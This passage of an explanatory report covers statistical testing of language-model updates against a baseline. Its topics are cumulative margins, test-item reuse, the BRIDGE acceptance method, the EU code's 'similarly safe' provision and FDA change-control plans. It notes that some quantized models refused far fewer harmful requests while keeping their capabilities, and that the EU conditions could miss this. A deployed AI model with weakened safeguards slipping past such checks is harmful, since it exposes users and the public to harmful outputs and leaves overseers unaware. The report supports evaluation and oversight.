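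The margin against the original then becomes a cumulative allowance. If the allowance is 2 pp of accuracy, the upper bound on each version's total loss since the original must stay below 2 pp, however many updates there have been. The developer can't use all of it in practice, because if a version is truly 1.5 pp worse than the original, showing that its loss is below 2 pp takes about 29,600 questions at a discordance rate of 12%. Versions further apart also tend to disagree on more items, which raises the number of questions needed. At a discordance rate of 20%, even a version with no true loss needs about 3,100 questions, compared with 1,855 at 12%.

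Adding up the measured losses between successive versions is a poor substitute for this direct test, because the measurement errors accumulate. The sum of ten independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.5 pp, has a standard error of 1.6 pp.

Reusing the test items also weakens the comparison. In one experiment, FDA researchers repeatedly modified and retrained several kinds of algorithm and tested them on the same small dataset. The algorithms' measured performance rose well above their true performance. If developers use past failures to improve each version, the newest model has an unfair advantage over the original on those items. Both models should therefore answer fresh items at regular intervals.

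Even a fixed baseline and fresh items can't guarantee control of errors forever. The usual methods for controlling errors over a long series of tests assume that the data don't change in character, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns, but users' requests do change. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the best model varied over time, even their strict policy ended with a model at about 63% sensitivity, while the original would have scored 77%. They suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. For a language model, this review should also reconsider the margins, since the consequences of an error may have changed.

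### BRIDGE, a stricter test for updates

The 5% error rate limits the chance that a particular bad build passes, but not the share of released builds that are bad. Suppose a developer tests 100 builds, of which 10 are harmless and 90 are bad, each worse than the baseline by exactly the margin. With 80% power and a 5% error rate, on average 8 harmless builds and 4.5 bad ones pass, so more than a third of the releases are bad.

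Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this kind of share for updates meant to improve a model. The models made predictions from tables of data, such as health surveys, and the main measure was weighted F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. In a typical trial, the update was the best of 173 variations on the current model, with 1,800 labelled examples for choosing and judging it.

BRIDGE splits the examples into three parts. It chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once for testing. It then resamples the combined test results 20,000 times. It accepts an update only if the 5th percentile of the gain is above 0.5 percentage points, and then makes the final choice using all 1,800 examples.

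Sunaryono compared this with accepting any update that scored higher on the examples used to choose it. Separate data, reserved from the start, showed whether each accepted update was a real improvement. The table gives the share of accepted updates that were not real improvements.

| Data | Any gain accepted | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
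| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further public datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

The reduction is large, but BRIDGE also accepts fewer useful updates. Per 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, it accepted 24.9 updates with a real gain above 0.5 pp, while the simpler rule accepted 59.5. The clinical result is also less certain than it looks, because the 12 tasks came from only six sources. When Sunaryono treated the sources as the units of analysis, the difference was not significant (p = 0.17).

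A simpler way to choose and judge on separate data is to set aside a third of the examples for judging the chosen update. This gave similar shares on the first four collections, from 0.0% to 1.9%. BRIDGE accepted more good updates than this split because it used every example both to choose and to judge.

McNemar's test did much worse on the synthetic tasks, where 34.8% of the updates it accepted were not improvements. Sunaryono attributes the weakness of such tests to choosing and judging updates on the same data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the share was still 26.0% when updates were judged on separate data. Another likely reason is that McNemar's test compares accuracy, while the study defined an improvement by weighted F1.

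BRIDGE tests for superiority. In the terms used for the 4-bit build, the upper bound on the loss would have to be below −0.5 pp, so a cheaper build that is slightly worse would almost never pass. The rule suits updates meant only to improve quality. Quality should rise over a series of such updates, although the study tested only single decisions and did not include language models.

### What regulators and developers specify

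The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's rules on the most advanced general-purpose models. It lets a company do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company does not have to send the regulator an updated report on the model every six months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

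To qualify for a given risk, such as help with biological weapons, the model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model's scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- The company knows of no difference in the model's tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

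The provision requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error, but gives no number for that margin or for "negligible". A reasonable statistical reading is that the upper bound on any increase in capability must be below a small limit, which the company has to choose.

The second condition guards against a model that is more capable than its reference, which is the opposite of what the accuracy margin guards against, so a 4-bit build that lost 10 pp would meet it. A build that kept its capabilities but refused far fewer harmful requests would also meet it, and several quantized models have behaved this way. Only the third condition would exclude such a build, but it concerns known differences, so a company that never tested refusals might not notice a problem.

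The code limits drift by requiring that a reference model either was on the market before the code's publication or has gone through the full risk assessment. A newer model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was similar to another model therefore can't become the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment.

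The US rules for medical devices address drift more directly. If the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes to an AI device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency recommends testing each modified device against the original and the last modified version, and describing the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

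The performance evaluation section of the 2024 text sets no numerical margin. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria and statistical tests, and the FDA reviews them with the plan. If a change fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A language model developer could adopt the same rule and allow a retest when faulty serving software caused the failure.

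Another provision prevents drift between products. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to existing devices. If the existing device has an approved plan for changes, the new device must match the version from before those changes. Later versions can serve as the standard only after the FDA has cleared them in a new application.

NVIDIA's comparison tool has a published default margin of 5%, but that is a setting for the tool's users, not a limit on NVIDIA's own releases. None of the company claims in Singh's audit came with a margin either. A developer who publishes a limit should also name the baseline. A limit of 1 pp below the previous version permits a total loss of up to 10 pp over ten releases, while the same limit measured against the original version permits a total loss of only 1 pp.
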